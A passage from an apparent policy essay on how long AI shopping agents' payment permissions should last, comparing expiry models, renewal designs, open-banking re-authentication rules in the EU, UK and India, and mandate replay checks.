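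| ERC-3009 transfer, used in x402 | Whoever signs for the buyer | The stablecoin's contract | 1 hour to 7 days for the buyer's instructions in tests by You and colleagues | Exact amount to one recipient |
| EIP-2612 permit | Whoever signs for the buyer | The stablecoin's contract, for submission only | About 31 hours in one test; later spending has no end date | Total allowance, payable to any recipient |
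| ERC-7715 permission | The app requests it and the user approves in the wallet | Programs on the blockchain | No end date unless the wallet adds a time condition | Total budget or periodic allowance, if added |

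## How long an authorisation should last

Sample authorisation lifetimes in payment specifications are mostly an hour or a day, and hardly any are explained. General security guidance is no more specific. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, recommends time limits on what users delegate to agents, but its advice on delegation gives no number. Designers therefore have to set their own limits, based on how long the task takes, how much money is at risk or how far they trust the agent, or use one limit for all cases.

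### Task time, money at risk and fixed defaults

The obvious method is to estimate how long a task takes and add a margin, which is roughly what AP2 recommends. This suits tasks of predictable length. If a checkout normally takes two minutes and almost never takes more than four, a five-minute permission will rarely expire before the checkout finishes.

Waiting for a lower price is harder to plan for because the waits vary widely. Suppose price drops arrive at random, after five days on average. With a TTL of five days, the agent would complete 63% of its errands. It would need a TTL of 15 days to complete 95% and 23 days to complete 99%. Whether the additional 4% are worth eight more days of spending authority depends on the risk, which this method does not measure.

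A designer can base the time limit on the risk, giving an agent less time to make a $2,000 purchase than a $20 one. The amount at risk depends on the permission's other limits, so a reusable $20 permission can be more dangerous than a single-use permission for a $2,000 sofa. The risk also depends on who might misuse the permission. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) gives the example of a thief who intercepts a travel agent's token on public Wi-Fi and uses it days later to change flights or add payments. A short time limit helps because that token, unlike an AP2 mandate, works for anyone who holds it.

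How long an authorisation should last also depends on how quickly it can be revoked. IDPro's *Token Lifetimes and Security in OAuth 2.0*, a guide for people who manage digital identities, suggests short-lived tokens for organisations that aren't ready to revoke tokens in real time. By the same reasoning, a wallet company that can block a permission within seconds can let it run longer.

The simplest method is a fixed default. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), still a draft, lets a permission last about 15 minutes when the user confirms the final purchase, and between 24 hours and 30 days when the agent shops alone. Amazon's Auto Buy requests last up to six months unless the customer cancels them, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Rufus price alerts*. In the OpenID Foundation's *Access token lifetime*, a discussion among people who write security standards for financial services,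 one participant calls 90 days a "magic number" under PSD2, the European Union's payment services law. These limits apply to different services, but such round numbers are probably based largely on convention.

A default limit is easy to explain, and it protects customers of companies that would otherwise set none. It helps less if customers don't know about it. Amazon's guide to AI shopping features, updated on 9 November 2026, explains Auto Buy's target price and payment method but doesn't mention the six-month limit.

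### Two hours, one hour and five minutes

*Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (Kim and Kim, March 2026) describes a website-access design in which a server issues keys to agents. When requesting a key, the user states how far they trust the agent, and the server looks up two time limits for that trust level in a table.

| Trust level | Example agent | Time allowed after first access | Deadline for the last access attempt |
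|---|---|---|---|
| High | Business agent | 2 hours | 1 day |
| Medium | Personal agent | 1 hour | 12 hours |
| Low | Casual agent | 5 minutes | 6 hours |

A low-trust agent can hold its key for several hours before using it, but has only five minutes once it logs in. A shopping permission could likewise allow a long wait for the right price but only a short time to complete the purchase.

Little supports these particular time limits. They appear as example rows in a database, and Kim and Kim don't argue for them or compare them with alternatives. Their tests checked only that the website logged agents out when their time expired, which it did in all five trials at each trust level. The website would presumably also have passed with limits of three hours or ten minutes.

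The researchers measured how long the agents took to start up, log in and retrieve the data they were allowed to see. High-trust agents averaged 127 seconds, medium-trust agents 140 and low-trust agents 138. Five minutes is about twice the time the low-trust agents needed, while two hours is 57 times what the high-trust agents needed. All the software ran on one computer system without network delays, and timing stopped before any purchase, so five minutes might be tight on a real shopping site. But these results don't justify giving a trusted agent two hours for a task that takes about two minutes at every trust level.

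Greater trust is a reason to accept more risk per hour, but it doesn't make a task take longer. A five-minute limit doesn't make an untrustworthy agent safe to use for a three-week price watch, because the agent can't do the job in that time. Restricting what the agent can access is more useful, and Kim and Kim's website also does this. In one test, it let a low-trust agent read the user's email address but withheld the phone number, which the site's mock purchase requires.

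Trust can also go out of date. In *AgentCap* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, each signed token records the agent's trust score when it is issued. If a web page misleads the agent an hour later, the token still carries the old score, although the software that guards each action also checks for revocation. A draft submitted to the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, instead has three security tiers based on risk. Risk seems the better basis for time limits on shopping, because an agent that can be trusted for a month to find cheap coffee may need a shorter limit when it has enough money to buy a sofa.

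### A model of waiting and risk

None of these methods compares the possible gain from waiting another day with the possible loss. A simple model can do this. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

A user asks an agent to buy something when its price drops. The wait is exponentially distributed with a mean of 5 days, so the chance of a drop in the next day is the same however long the agent has already waited. The completion rate, m, is 0.2 a day. If the permission expires before the price drops, the user misses a saving of c = $10. For comparison, EcomCrew's *Amazon's Rufus Can Now Buy Things for You* reports that Auto Buy customers save an average of 20% per purchase, which would be $10 on a $50 item.

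Each day the agent's authority stays active adds an expected loss, q. If the agent can lose at most $100, q = $0.20 corresponds to a 1-in-500 chance each day of losing the full amount.

Suppose first that the authority lasts until the expiry date even if the agent has already made the purchase. A permission with a TTL of T days then has an expected cost of

**q × T + c × e^(−mT)**

The first part is the risk from T days of authority. The second is the missed saving multiplied by the chance that the price hasn't dropped by day T. A longer TTL raises the first part and lowers the second, and the total is smallest when

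**T = ln(cm/q) / m**

where ln is the natural logarithm. At q = $0.20, the best TTL is 11.5 days, by which time the agent has completed 90% of such errands. At q = $2, the best TTL is zero, so the user shouldn't grant the permission at all. The expected gain from waiting is at most cm = $2 a day, and the risk already cancels that on the first day.

Under the formula, the best TTL gets shorter as the amount at risk grows, but less than proportionally. Doubling q from $0.20 to $0.40 shortens it from 11.5 days to 8, a cut of about 30%.

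It also exposes a weakness in the task-time method, which sets the TTL by adding a margin to the expected task time. At q = $0.20, the best TTL rises to about 18 days if the average wait is 20 days instead of 5. But if the average wait is 50 days, the best TTL is zero, because a day of waiting gains only $0.20 on average, which is no more than q. The task-time method would give this errand the longest TTL of the three.

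### When the permission ends with the purchase

A single-use permission stops carrying risk once the agent has bought the item. Each day the agent is still waiting, the user expects to gain $2 and lose q. If the wait is exponentially distributed and q is constant, this comparison is the same every day. The user should therefore give an open-ended permission if q is below $2 and no permission if q is above $2, and a TTL in between is never the best choice.

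In practice, an older request is more likely to produce an unwanted order, because the user may have bought the shoes elsewhere, need a different size or have forgotten asking. If q starts at zero and grows by $0.10 a day, it reaches $2 on day 20, so the best TTL is 20 days.

The table shows the expected cost of each version.

| TTL | Authority lasts until expiry, q = $0.20 | Authority ends with the purchase, q = $0.20 | Authority ends with the purchase, q grows by $0.10 a day |
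|---|---|---|---|
| No permission | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 5 days | $4.68 | $4.31 | $4.34 |
| 11.5 days | $3.30 | $1.90 | $2.68 |
| 20 days | $4.18 | $1.16 | $2.45 |
| 30 days | $6.02 | $1.02 | $2.48 |
| Open-ended | No maximum | $1.00 | $2.50 |

At a TTL of 11.5 days, making the permission single-use cuts the expected cost from $3.30 to $1.90. Changing the TTL in the first version would not lower the expected cost, because 11.5 days is already the best choice there.

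In the last column, expiry after 20 days saves only 5 cents compared with an open-ended permission, because the agent has completed 98% of the errands by then and stopping the remaining 2% saves an average of $2.50 each. The exact date matters little, provided it isn't too early. A TTL of 30 days costs 3 cents more than the best one, while a TTL of 10 days costs 38 cents more.

These small differences depend on the assumption that the price always drops eventually. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it never will. Each day without a drop then makes a future drop less likely. After 11 days the chance of a future drop has fallen to 10%, and another day of waiting gains only $0.20 on average. With constant q = $0.20, the best TTL is therefore 11 days, even for a single-use permission.

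Single-use permissions, then, should have an expiry date because requests go stale and prices may never drop. It also matters who enforces the single use. According to AP2's *Agent Authorization*, the agent narrows its open mandate after a successful purchase, often so far that it can't use the mandate again. If a faulty agent skips this step and no wallet or shop keeps its own record, the authority lasts until expiry and the problems in the first column apply. A designer who can't count on anyone besides the agent to enforce single use should choose a shorter TTL.

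Nobody has measured q for shopping agents, so the model can't give a real expiry date. Its break-even point is easier to use. With these numbers and a $100 limit, the permission is worth giving if the daily chance of losing the whole $100 is below 1 in 50. Most people could judge whether an agent is safer than that, even if they couldn't tell a risk of 1 in 500 from 1 in 1,000.

### Four errands

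A flash sale has a known end, after which the agent can't get the sale price and its authority to spend only adds risk. Amazon scheduled its 2026 Prime Day sale for 23–26 June, so a permission for that sale should end on the night of the 26th, with perhaps a few more minutes for a payment in progress. A permission approved the night before a shorter sale also needs a start time, so that the agent can't use it overnight. Even with a valid permission, an agent that checks prices every 30 minutes, as Auto Buy does, could miss a 20-minute sale.

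For a price watch, Amazon's six months looks long compared with the model's 20 days, but Amazon combines it with other limits. EcomCrew reports that each request buys one unit and that a customer can have only one active request per item. The customer also has 24 hours to cancel an order, which limits the harm from a stale request if they see the notification in time. The expiry date should still depend on the goods. A request in November for a child's winter boots should end well before May, when the child will need a larger size and the shop's clearance price could trigger the purchase.

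When an agent buys groceries every month, the spending limit matters more than the expiry date. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes a consumer who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month. The first purchase, for $70, and the next two are within the limit, but a fourth could exceed it while the payment credential is still valid, so an expiry date wouldn't prevent the overspending.

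An expiry date limits how long the agent keeps buying after the household's needs change. Suppose the agent spends $48 a month on infant formula. If the baby stops needing it at a random point during the permission, and the parents notice only when the agent asks to renew, the unwanted orders last for half the permission's length on average. That comes to about $288 with a 12-month permission and $72 with a three-month one, although with the shorter permission the parents must answer four renewal requests a year instead of one.

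Amazon's Scheduled Actions avoid this choice. They can put items in a cart for the customer to review before checkout, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026). Such a schedule can safely run for years because it gives the agent no lasting authority to pay.

A payment for one data request needs the shortest permission. An agent that pays a website one cent for a stock price usually expects an answer within seconds. SPT-Txn, another draft submitted to the IETF, defines a token that covers a single declared action and expires in seconds. An attacker who takes control of the agent can't use that token for anything else.

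Even for one-cent payments, a permission can be too short. If the website's clock runs ten seconds fast, a five-second token will have expired before it arrives. A thirty-second token would allow for that. An expired token does little harm, since the agent can try again once it has confirmed that the first payment didn't go through. But no user will approve thousands of one-cent payments individually, so the tokens have to be issued under a longer permission.

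### Short permissions inside a long one

Ordinary software solves this problem by renewing access. The OpenID Foundation discussion includes a suggestion that servers granting access for months should issue short-lived access tokens together with refresh tokens. The software exchanges the refresh tokens for new access tokens, so it never holds a months-long access token and the user doesn't have to log in every hour.

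Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, adapt this approach to agents that work on a schedule. In their framework, AgentBound, the owner signs a "standing delegation" that names the agent and sets its maximum authority, its schedule and a final expiry date. At the start of each cycle, the system uses the standing delegation to create a short-lived permission for that cycle's task, with no more authority than the delegation allows. The agent can't buy anything with the standing delegation itself.

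Suppose a family signs a standing delegation on 1 February that lets an agent buy groceries every Saturday until 30 April. Each Saturday morning, the system gives the agent a permission that lasts an hour and refers to the family's current rules. If the parents ban energy drinks on Wednesday, the ban applies to that Saturday's order without a new approval. A thief who stole the Saturday permission would have at most an hour to use it.

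The refreshed rules help only if somebody changes them. If the parents forget about the infant formula, AgentBound will create a valid permission for every unwanted order until the standing delegation expires. Kaul and colleagues acknowledge that the system depends on the quality of its rules. They have published a plan for testing it but no results.

Mastercard's draft also places short permissions inside longer ones. The user signs a permission that lasts up to 30 days, and the agent's final records for a purchase under it last about five minutes. The agent can make new records, so only the user's permission limits how long it can shop.

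An agent may also pass some of its authority to other agents, such as one that compares prices and another that pays. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) requires that a sub-agent's TTL be no longer than that of the agent above it. This rule alone doesn't prevent a sub-agent's permission from outlasting the main agent's. If the main agent receives a one-hour permission at 9:00 and gives a sub-agent one hour at 9:50, the two TTLs are equal, but the main agent's permission expires at 10:00 and the sub-agent's runs until 10:50.

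Tallam's design checks the whole chain of agents. The sub-agent can use only authority that every agent above it still holds, so its permission stops working at 10:00. A shop that checked only the sub-agent's record would keep accepting orders for another 50 minutes. *AgentCap* avoids the problem by comparing end times instead of durations. *AIP* also rejects any attempt to extend an inherited expiry, and it expects short-lived sub-agents to need only minutes. In Tallam's tests of the core software, inherited limits held in every trial, but the tests didn't involve live agents.

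Inherited expiry limits how long sub-agents can spend, but not how many there are. *AgentCap* also requires that a sub-agent's budget of calls not exceed its parent's, but this condition applies to each sub-agent separately. A parent with five calls could therefore create ten sub-agents with five calls each. Together they could make 50 calls before the shared deadline, unless the system also counts all their calls against the parent's budget.

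### Renewal that never ends

Automatic renewal can defeat the purpose of expiry, because the agent's authority continues without anyone having to act. For example, a five-minute permission that renews itself for a year gives the agent in effect the same authority as a one-year permission.

Tallam's architecture shows how this can happen even under strict rules. Every permission must have an end date, and a controller handles long tasks by renewing permissions repeatedly. Each renewal can be audited. If the controller's own authority comes from the user and has an end date, the renewals stop when that authority expires. If the controller is the original source of authority, it can keep renewing permissions for as long as it runs. The audit record would help an investigator afterwards, but few users would read 288 entries a day.

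AgentBound's final expiry date is a better answer, provided only the owner can sign the next standing delegation. The date also has to be reasonably close, since the design would allow a standing delegation that lasts ten years.

Some systems end an authorisation after a period of inactivity. An IETF draft on refresh tokens covers timeout and expiration separately and has a section on indefinite expiration. A timeout that restarts with each use would end a permission that the agent had stopped using. It wouldn't stop a retry loop, which uses the permission constantly, and it would stop the formula orders only if it were shorter than a month.

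Renewal can also restore less authority than the agent had before. In the *Agent Auth Protocol*, an expired agent that becomes active again regains only its default powers, which need no further approval from the user. If those defaults cover only searching and comparing prices, the agent can resume those tasks but can't pay until the user agrees. If the company includes payment in the defaults, the agent regains its spending power and gets a new time limit.

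The budget also has to carry over from one permission to the next. An agent with a $100 budget that resets with every hourly permission can spend $2,400 a day. For the family's groceries, what the agent has already spent that month should therefore count against each Saturday's permission. The permissions can then renew automatically until 30 April, but on 1 May the agent has to ask the parents.

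## What interruptions and repeated approvals cost the user

If the parents miss the agent's request on 1 May, no groceries arrive the following Saturday. A time limit interrupts the work in this way whenever the permission ends before the job does. But if the agent asks every week, the parents may start approving requests without reading them, or choose a permission that lasts for years so that the requests stop.

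### Expiry in the middle of a task

A missed price drop costs the user only the saving, but permission that expires partway through an errand can leave them worse off than if the agent had never started. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a weekend in Lisbon for at most $800 and gives it until 6 p.m. At 5:50 the agent buys a non-refundable flight for $420, then starts comparing hotels. At 6:05 it finds a good room for $300 but can't pay for it. The user now has a flight but no hotel, and the room may be gone by the time they renew the permission.

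A more careful agent would have found the room first, noticed that it had ten minutes left, and asked for more time before buying anything. Automatically extending a permission while a task is in progress would badly weaken the time limit, because an agent stuck in a retry loop also has a task in progress. A grace period that covered only the hotel, capped at the remaining $380, would be less risky.

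*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, the September 2026 review, describes another problem with tokens that expire partway through a job. The system asks for authorisation again without reconstructing the job's purpose. Someone who sees "Renew shopping permission?" on their phone at dinner has little information on which to base a decision. A prompt such as "Flight booked for $420. Hotel still to book, up to $380. Continue until 9 p.m.?" takes a few seconds longer to read but shows them what they would be approving.

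The review also covers the reverse case, in which the token is still valid but the task is finished or the user has changed the instructions. A clock can't detect either, so the review suggests that systems also track when the user gave approval, how far the task has progressed and how many times the agent has acted. A system could then end the Lisbon permission as soon as the agent booked the hotel, so the user could safely set a later deadline.

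### Requests that nobody reads

According to the same review, asking for authorisation too often tires users and leads them to grant broad "remember my approval" permissions, while asking too rarely leaves outdated authority in place. Remembered approvals are also risky. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Consent Outlives Context* that an approval an agent keeps from one task to the next can outlast the circumstances in which the user gave it.

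Fatigue can make a shorter permission less safe than a longer one. Take the monthly order of infant formula, and suppose the parents properly read a share p of the renewal requests and approve the rest out of habit. If each permission lasts T days, the unwanted orders continue for an average of

**T × (1/p − 1/2) days**

If a permission lasts T days, the next renewal request comes an average of T/2 days after the baby's last bottle. Each request the parents approve without reading adds another T days of unwanted orders. With 90-day permissions and parents who read 90% of the requests, the unwanted orders continue for an average of 55 days. If monthly requests annoy the parents so much that they read only 30%, the average rises to 85 days. Monthly renewal stops the orders sooner than quarterly renewal only if the parents still read more than about 43% of the monthly requests.

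Those reading rates are invented. People who approve one request by habit will probably do the same with the next, which would make frequent requests look even worse. The formula also assumes that the parents approve any request they don't read. If they ignore a request instead, the permission lapses and the orders stop.

The review recommends saving approval requests for decisions that matter and showing enough detail for the user to make them. A request should show what the agent wants to do and to whom, what authority it is acting on, and which sources influenced it. The user should be able to approve once, narrow the permission, edit the details or refuse. For the formula, the screen might show three orders and $144 spent since the last renewal, with an option to buy one more tin and then stop.

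Identifying which decisions matter is harder. One pattern in the review requires the user's approval for every high-risk action, including payments, deletions and changes to permissions. Applied literally, this would rule out every unattended purchase. A shopping system needs finer divisions that treat a $12 bag of coffee differently from a $2,000 sofa.

The review calls calibration the key open question and recommends that evaluations report how many approvals a design requires as well as how many attacks it prevents. A direct test for shopping agents would give similar shoppers the same errands, with permissions lasting a day, a week or a month, and then include a request they should refuse. Comparing the share who refused in each group would show how much frequent requests wear down attention.

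### The 90-day rule in open banking

The closest large-scale evidence on repeated approval comes from open banking, which lets customers give outside companies access to their bank accounts. A budgeting app can show balances from several banks on one screen, and accounting software can collect a small firm's transactions overnight. PSD2, the EU's payment services law, requires "strong customer authentication", such as a password plus a confirmation on a phone, whenever a customer accesses an account online. The rule also applies to access through an outside app, so without an exemption the firm's owner would have to log in for every overnight update.

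The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts the detailed standards, created an exemption in rules that took effect in September 2019. A bank could skip the check if the customer had passed it the first time and at least every 90 days afterwards. According to the EBA's *Final Report on Draft RTS Amending the RTS on SCA&CSC* (2022), a check at every access would have undermined the business viability of these services. Users came to resent the 90-day limit, even though it relaxed a stricter rule.

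Banks could choose whether to let customers go 90 days between logins. Some did, others asked for a login more often, and some asked every time. A customer with accounts at four banks had to log in about 16 times a year even if all four allowed the full 90 days, and the deadlines could fall on different dates.

Many customers didn't log in again. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed the rule in *Changes to the SCA-RTS and to the guidance* (2021), which cites one trade association's report that apps were losing around 20–40% of customers at the 90-day mark. It also cites a trade association's finding that between 35% and 87% of customers stopped using the services because of the logins. The FCA gives no method for either range, and the associations' members may have had a commercial interest in ending the rule. The logins plausibly drove customers away, but how many left is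 very uncertain.

Even the lower range would add up quickly. If 20% of the remaining customers left at each renewal, 41% would remain after four renewals, or about a year. If 40% left each time, only 13% would remain. With renewals every 180 days, the same loss rates would leave 64% and 36% after about a year. The actual loss rate probably falls from one renewal to the next because the least interested customers leave first.

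Some of the people who left had presumably stopped using the app and didn't care that its access had ended. For them the time limit worked as intended. The study of replaced payment cards has the same ambiguity.

Others lost access without choosing to. *Response to public hearing on the Consultation paper*, a submission to the EBA that argues for the outside companies, criticizes a "cliff-edge 90-day rule" and notes that a customer who tried to renew could still lose the connection because the bank's software wasn't working. A shopping permission could lapse the same way if the wallet's approval screen was down on the night it expired.

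### Easier renewals in Britain, fewer in the EU

The FCA kept the 90-day interval in November 2021 but made each renewal easier. Customers still authenticate with the bank when they first connect an app. After that, they reconfirm their consent in the app at least every 90 days, and the FCA encourages banks not to demand another login without good reason. The change took effect on 26 March 2022, and the FCA wanted banks to adopt it widely by 30 September, according to The Paypers' *OBIE agrees with FCA's delay to 90-day SCA rule change* (2022).

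Several app companies had wanted the FCA to go further and treat continued use, or a failure to object, as consent. Other respondents feared that inactive customers might not realise they had to act to stop sharing their data. The FCA insisted on explicit consent. One confirmation can cover several accounts if the app identifies each of them. A customer who doesn't reply loses the service, but the app can resume it once they confirm.

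The EU still requires users to log in to their bank again, but every 180 days instead of every 90. The EBA proposed the longer interval in October 2021 and received 1,278 responses. Some respondents preferred 90 days because a longer gap gives a fraudster more time, while others asked for a year or more because they considered the risk of fraud low. The EBA kept 180 days to balance security, innovation and competition. It had no power to abolish the repeat logins, because PSD2 requires them. The new interval has applied since 25 July 2023, the date given in FIN's *SCA amendments to apply from 25 July 2023* (2022).

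The EBA also made it mandatory, rather than optional, for banks to skip the login between renewals when a customer uses an outside app, unless the bank has documented reasons to suspect unauthorised or fraudulent access. This combines a long fixed interval with an extra check when something looks wrong. A wallet company could treat a shopping agent the same way, with a permission that lasts for months but needs fresh approval if the agent orders from an unfamiliar shop.

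During the changeover, the EBA let banks finish any 90-day period already under way. It had considered asking everyone to log in on the first day of the new rule, but feared that people who had just renewed wouldn't understand why they had to renew again, and that some would lose their connections by accident.

Both documents predate the changes they describe, so they can't show which approach kept more customers. A shopping agent could use both approaches. One screen could list the running shoes, the coffee and the groceries so the user could renew all three at once, and the interval between renewals could be longer for the coffee than for anything expensive.

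### Seeing an account and spending from it

The EU exemption covers only account balances and the past 90 days of transactions, without sensitive payment data. An app with a forgotten permission can therefore still collect data on what a former user buys, which is a loss of privacy, but the exemption doesn't let it pay anyone. PSD2 requires separate authentication to start a payment. The law also bases such exemptions partly on the level of risk, and authority to spend carries more risk than access to account data. The EBA's 180 days is therefore no guide to how long an agent should be able to spend.

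The evidence from open banking about customers is more useful. When people had to act to keep a service, a substantial share of them didn't, and some of those people probably wanted to keep it. The problem could be worse with shopping agents. When a budgeting app loses its connection, the user sees out-of-date balances and can work out that they need to log in. But someone waiting for an agent to buy shoes at a lower price can't tell whether the permission has lapsed or the price just hasn't fallen. The agent therefore needs to notify its user when a permission ends, and ideally also a few days before.

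The EU's next payments regulation adds a control that doesn't depend on a deadline. Banks will have to provide dashboards where customers can monitor, withdraw or re-establish the access they have given to outside companies, according to Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. Negotiators agreed on the regulation in November 2025, and HSF Kramer's *The new EU payments rulebook* says it will apply 21 months after it enters into force. A dashboard would make it easy for customers who open it to restore a lapsed permission, but it wouldn't help those who don't.

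### Warnings before a payment in India

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, relies heavily on warnings. Its 2026 framework for "e-mandates" covers standing instructions for payments from cards, prepaid accounts and UPI, the country's instant payment system. The customer must pass an additional authentication check, such as a one-time password, to register the mandate and to make the first payment, but one check can cover both.

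The Indian Express' *Reserve Bank of India revises e-mandate norms* reports that later payments of up to 15,000 rupees need no further check. The limit is 100,000 rupees for insurance premiums, mutual fund subscriptions and credit card bills. If the amount varies between payments, the customer can set a maximum.

The card or account issuer must send the customer a notice at least 24 hours before each payment, stating the merchant's name, the amount, the time and the reason. It must send a second notice after the payment. Asianet Newsable's *RBI's new e-mandate* quotes the rule that lets the customer opt out of "any particular transaction or the e-mandate". Automatic top-ups for road toll tags and public transport cards are exempt from the advance notice, presumably because a driver who needs a top-up at a toll gate can't wait 24 hours for it.

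Along with warnings, the RBI requires every e-mandate to state how long it is valid, which AP2 leaves optional. But the RBI's framework also lets banks move an existing mandate to a reissued card. This is convenient, but it means that replacing a card no longer ends the mandate by accident.

A day's notice before each charge would work well for the infant formula. The parents would see "$48 tomorrow" every month and could cancel the first unwanted order, instead of discovering it when the permission came up for renewal. The notices would also reveal an agent stuck in a fast loop, since the one repeating the $20 order would send 120 of them in an hour, a day before any money moved.

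For a flash sale, though, a 24-hour wait is too long. It would also be a nuisance for the shoes, because the price might go back up before the payment went through. India's framework deals with recurring payments, where the company usually knows the date in advance, but the date of a price-watching agent's purchase depends on when the price drops.

The authentication threshold applies to each payment, so ten payments of 14,000 rupees would move 140,000 rupees without an additional check, though under the Indian rules each would at least trigger a notice. If a wallet company copied the threshold but left out the notices, an agent stuck in a loop could keep spending without the user being notified.

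The RBI proposed further controls on 23 November 2026. According to Business Standard's *RBI proposes greater customer control over digital payments to curb fraud* (2026), customers would be able to set their own transaction limits, block outgoing debits with a "Stop Switch", and have a trusted person authenticate high-value transfers. A single switch would help someone who sees strange charges and can't tell which of their agents is responsible. It might also block a rent payment, so it is better suited to emergencies than to routinely ending permissions.

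### Limits per payment and per period in the UK

With British variable recurring payments, the customer authenticates once and agrees to a maximum for each payment and for the total in each period, such as a month. A company can then collect different sums at different times within those limits. These payments are designed to avoid a new authentication every time, according to eMarketer's *UK regulator streamlines open banking by axing 90-day re-authentication mandate*, which described plans for a mid-2022 rollout.

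Suppose a customer allows £50 per payment and £200 per month. A faulty system can take £50 four times before it reaches the monthly limit, and the customer can have several ordinary payments in the same month without approving any of them. AP2 has no equivalent constraint.

These payments were first planned for "sweeping", which moves money between one person's own accounts. A mistaken transfer is then inconvenient, but the customer still has the money. The same limits carry more risk when an agent pays shops, because a mistaken payment goes to someone else. The monthly limit also resets, so these permissions still need an end date.

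### Stated willingness to let an agent pay

Surveys from 2026 differ widely on how many people want an agent to spend for them, largely because they ask about different things. In April, 48% of consumers were at least somewhat interested in having AI agents shop for groceries or plan meals, according to PYMNTS's *AI Shopping Agents Put New Pressure on Payments Companies* (2026). The same share would let an autonomous assistant manage their subscriptions, and 44% were somewhat interested in using one to buy gifts. PYMNTS did the research with Paymentology, a payments company.

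Someone can want AI to help with the groceries and still expect to approve the purchase themselves. People are less enthusiastic about letting AI handle the payment itself. According to a separate PYMNTS article, 23% of American consumers trust it to do so.

The closest evidence on unattended purchases comes from a survey of British and American fashion shoppers that ACI Worldwide, another payments company, commissioned. Sataua reports that 7% would allow an AI assistant to buy without approval under predefined conditions, and more than half were uncomfortable with AI buying on their behalf. Similarly, 6% of consumers in another PYMNTS survey would let an agent buy on its own. The articles on the April and fashion surveys give no sample sizes. Fashion may also be a hard case, since colour and fit are difficult to specify in advance, and people might be more comfortable letting an agent buy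 coffee.

None of these surveys measures what people do. A respondent who has never used a purchasing agent has to imagine one, and attitudes may change after a few successful orders. Shoppers might loosen their controls with experience, as Claude Code's users did. They might equally say they want to approve every purchase and then tire of it, as open banking would suggest.

The fashion shoppers preferred features that leave the payment to them. Price-drop alerts and comparisons between retailers were the most popular, with 35% choosing each. For the shoe errand, an alert followed by one tap gives the user most of what they wanted without giving an agent lasting authority to pay. The user loses out only if the price rises again before they see the message, so an alert is a poor substitute for an agent in a 20-minute sale but a very good one when prices stay low for a week.

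### Fewer requests or shorter permissions

The effect of each control on a user's attention is easiest to compare for a single household. Suppose its agent normally places 100 orders a year, 92 for less than $50 and eight for more. In the table, each control is the only limit on the agent's spending.

| Control | Messages a year | If the user ignores a message | What a faulty agent can still do |
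|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every order | 100 requests | That order doesn't go through | Buy whatever the user approves without reading |
| Approval above $50 | 8 requests | That order doesn't go through | Place any number of orders below $50 |
| Notice a day before each order | 100 notices | The order goes through | Keep buying until the user objects |
| Alert after each order | 100 alerts | Nothing changes, as the agent has already paid | Keep buying until the user objects |
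| Renewal every 30 days | 12 requests | All orders stop | Spend freely for up to 30 days |
| Renewal every 90 days | 4 requests | All orders stop | Spend freely for up to 90 days |

A user who ignores a payment notice has in effect agreed to the payment, but a user who ignores a request to renew the agent's permission lets that permission expire. Notices therefore work well for attentive people, who can stop an unwanted order without losing the rest of the service. Expiry protects people who have forgotten about the agent or muted its messages, but it also cuts off attentive people who are travelling when the request arrives.

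A hundred notices a year may cause the fatigue they are meant to prevent. A weekly summary would reduce them to 52, but an agent stuck in a loop could place many unwanted orders between summaries. A better approach would be to summarize ordinary orders weekly and send an immediate alert for anything unusual, such as a second order for the same item within an hour.

Requiring approval only above a threshold takes the least attention per dollar protected, since the user reviews only the eight largest orders. It doesn't limit small orders, but the household could cap those at $300 every 30 days and renew the whole permission every 90 days. A faulty agent could then spend at most $900 on small orders before the next renewal, and it would need approval for any large one. The user would receive 12 requests a year, eight for large orders and four for renewals. Renewing every 30 days with no other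 limit would also take 12 requests a year, but it would allow unlimited spending between renewals.

It can make sense for an agent to request approval because of the type of purchase as well as the amount. In an example from PYMNTS, someone who tells an agent to book a holiday for less than $3,000 approves a budget, but not necessarily a nonrefundable fare or travel insurance. The article describes the Legal Context Protocol, a system that halts unfamiliar purchases as well as expensive ones until a person approves them. In the Lisbon errand, a request before the agent bought the nonrefundable flight would have been worth the interruption, even though $420 was well within the budget.

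Notices, alerts and thresholds produce a message only when the agent tries to spend, so a price watch that has found nothing can stay silent for a year and then buy winter boots in a size the child has outgrown. An expiry date prompts a question even when the agent hasn't tried to buy anything. The user can answer "Still looking for size 9 running shoes under $100? The lowest price so far is $108" with one tap, and a shopper who has already bought a pair can ignore it and let the agent's authority expire.

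## Spending that continues despite an expiry date, and who pays for it

Once a permission lapses, the agent can't start a new purchase under it, but money may still leave the user's account. A shop can charge for an order it accepted the day before, and a subscription the agent took out can renew for years. Some overspending happens well before the deadline, when an agent uses a permission twice, shares a budget with another agent, or works from a limit that the user has since lowered.

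### One permission, two payments

Suppose the agent sends its closed mandate for the $94 shoes, gets no reply, and sends the same mandate again ten seconds later. The signature is valid and the permission doesn't expire for weeks, so a program that checks only those two things will let both payments through.

Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) studied this problem in AP2 before version 0.2 came out. In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, they found that the specification didn't require anyone to check whether an agent had already used a mandate. They propose a program that sits between the agent and the merchant. Each mandate carries a unique number and a digital fingerprint of the task, the agent, the merchant and the permitted action. When a request arrives, the program checks the signature and the mandate's age, then recalculates the fingerprint from the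 request and refuses the request if the two fingerprints differ. Finally, it looks for the number in its records and adds it if it isn't there. It does both in a single step, so two copies of a request that arrive together can't both pass.

The researchers compared this program with one that checked only signatures and expiry dates, using simulated agents and a mock merchant. They tried three kinds of misuse: repeating a payment, using its mandate for a different purchase, and redirecting the payment. The full program stopped all three, while the simpler one stopped none. The number check alone caught only plain repeats, and the fingerprint alone caught only the other two.

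The perfect score follows almost directly from the rules, because a program that rejects every number it has seen before will catch every repeat unless its records fail. A program with no record of past payments has no way to recognise a repeat. The test shows that the check keeps working under heavy load, but it doesn't measure how often real agents send a mandate twice.

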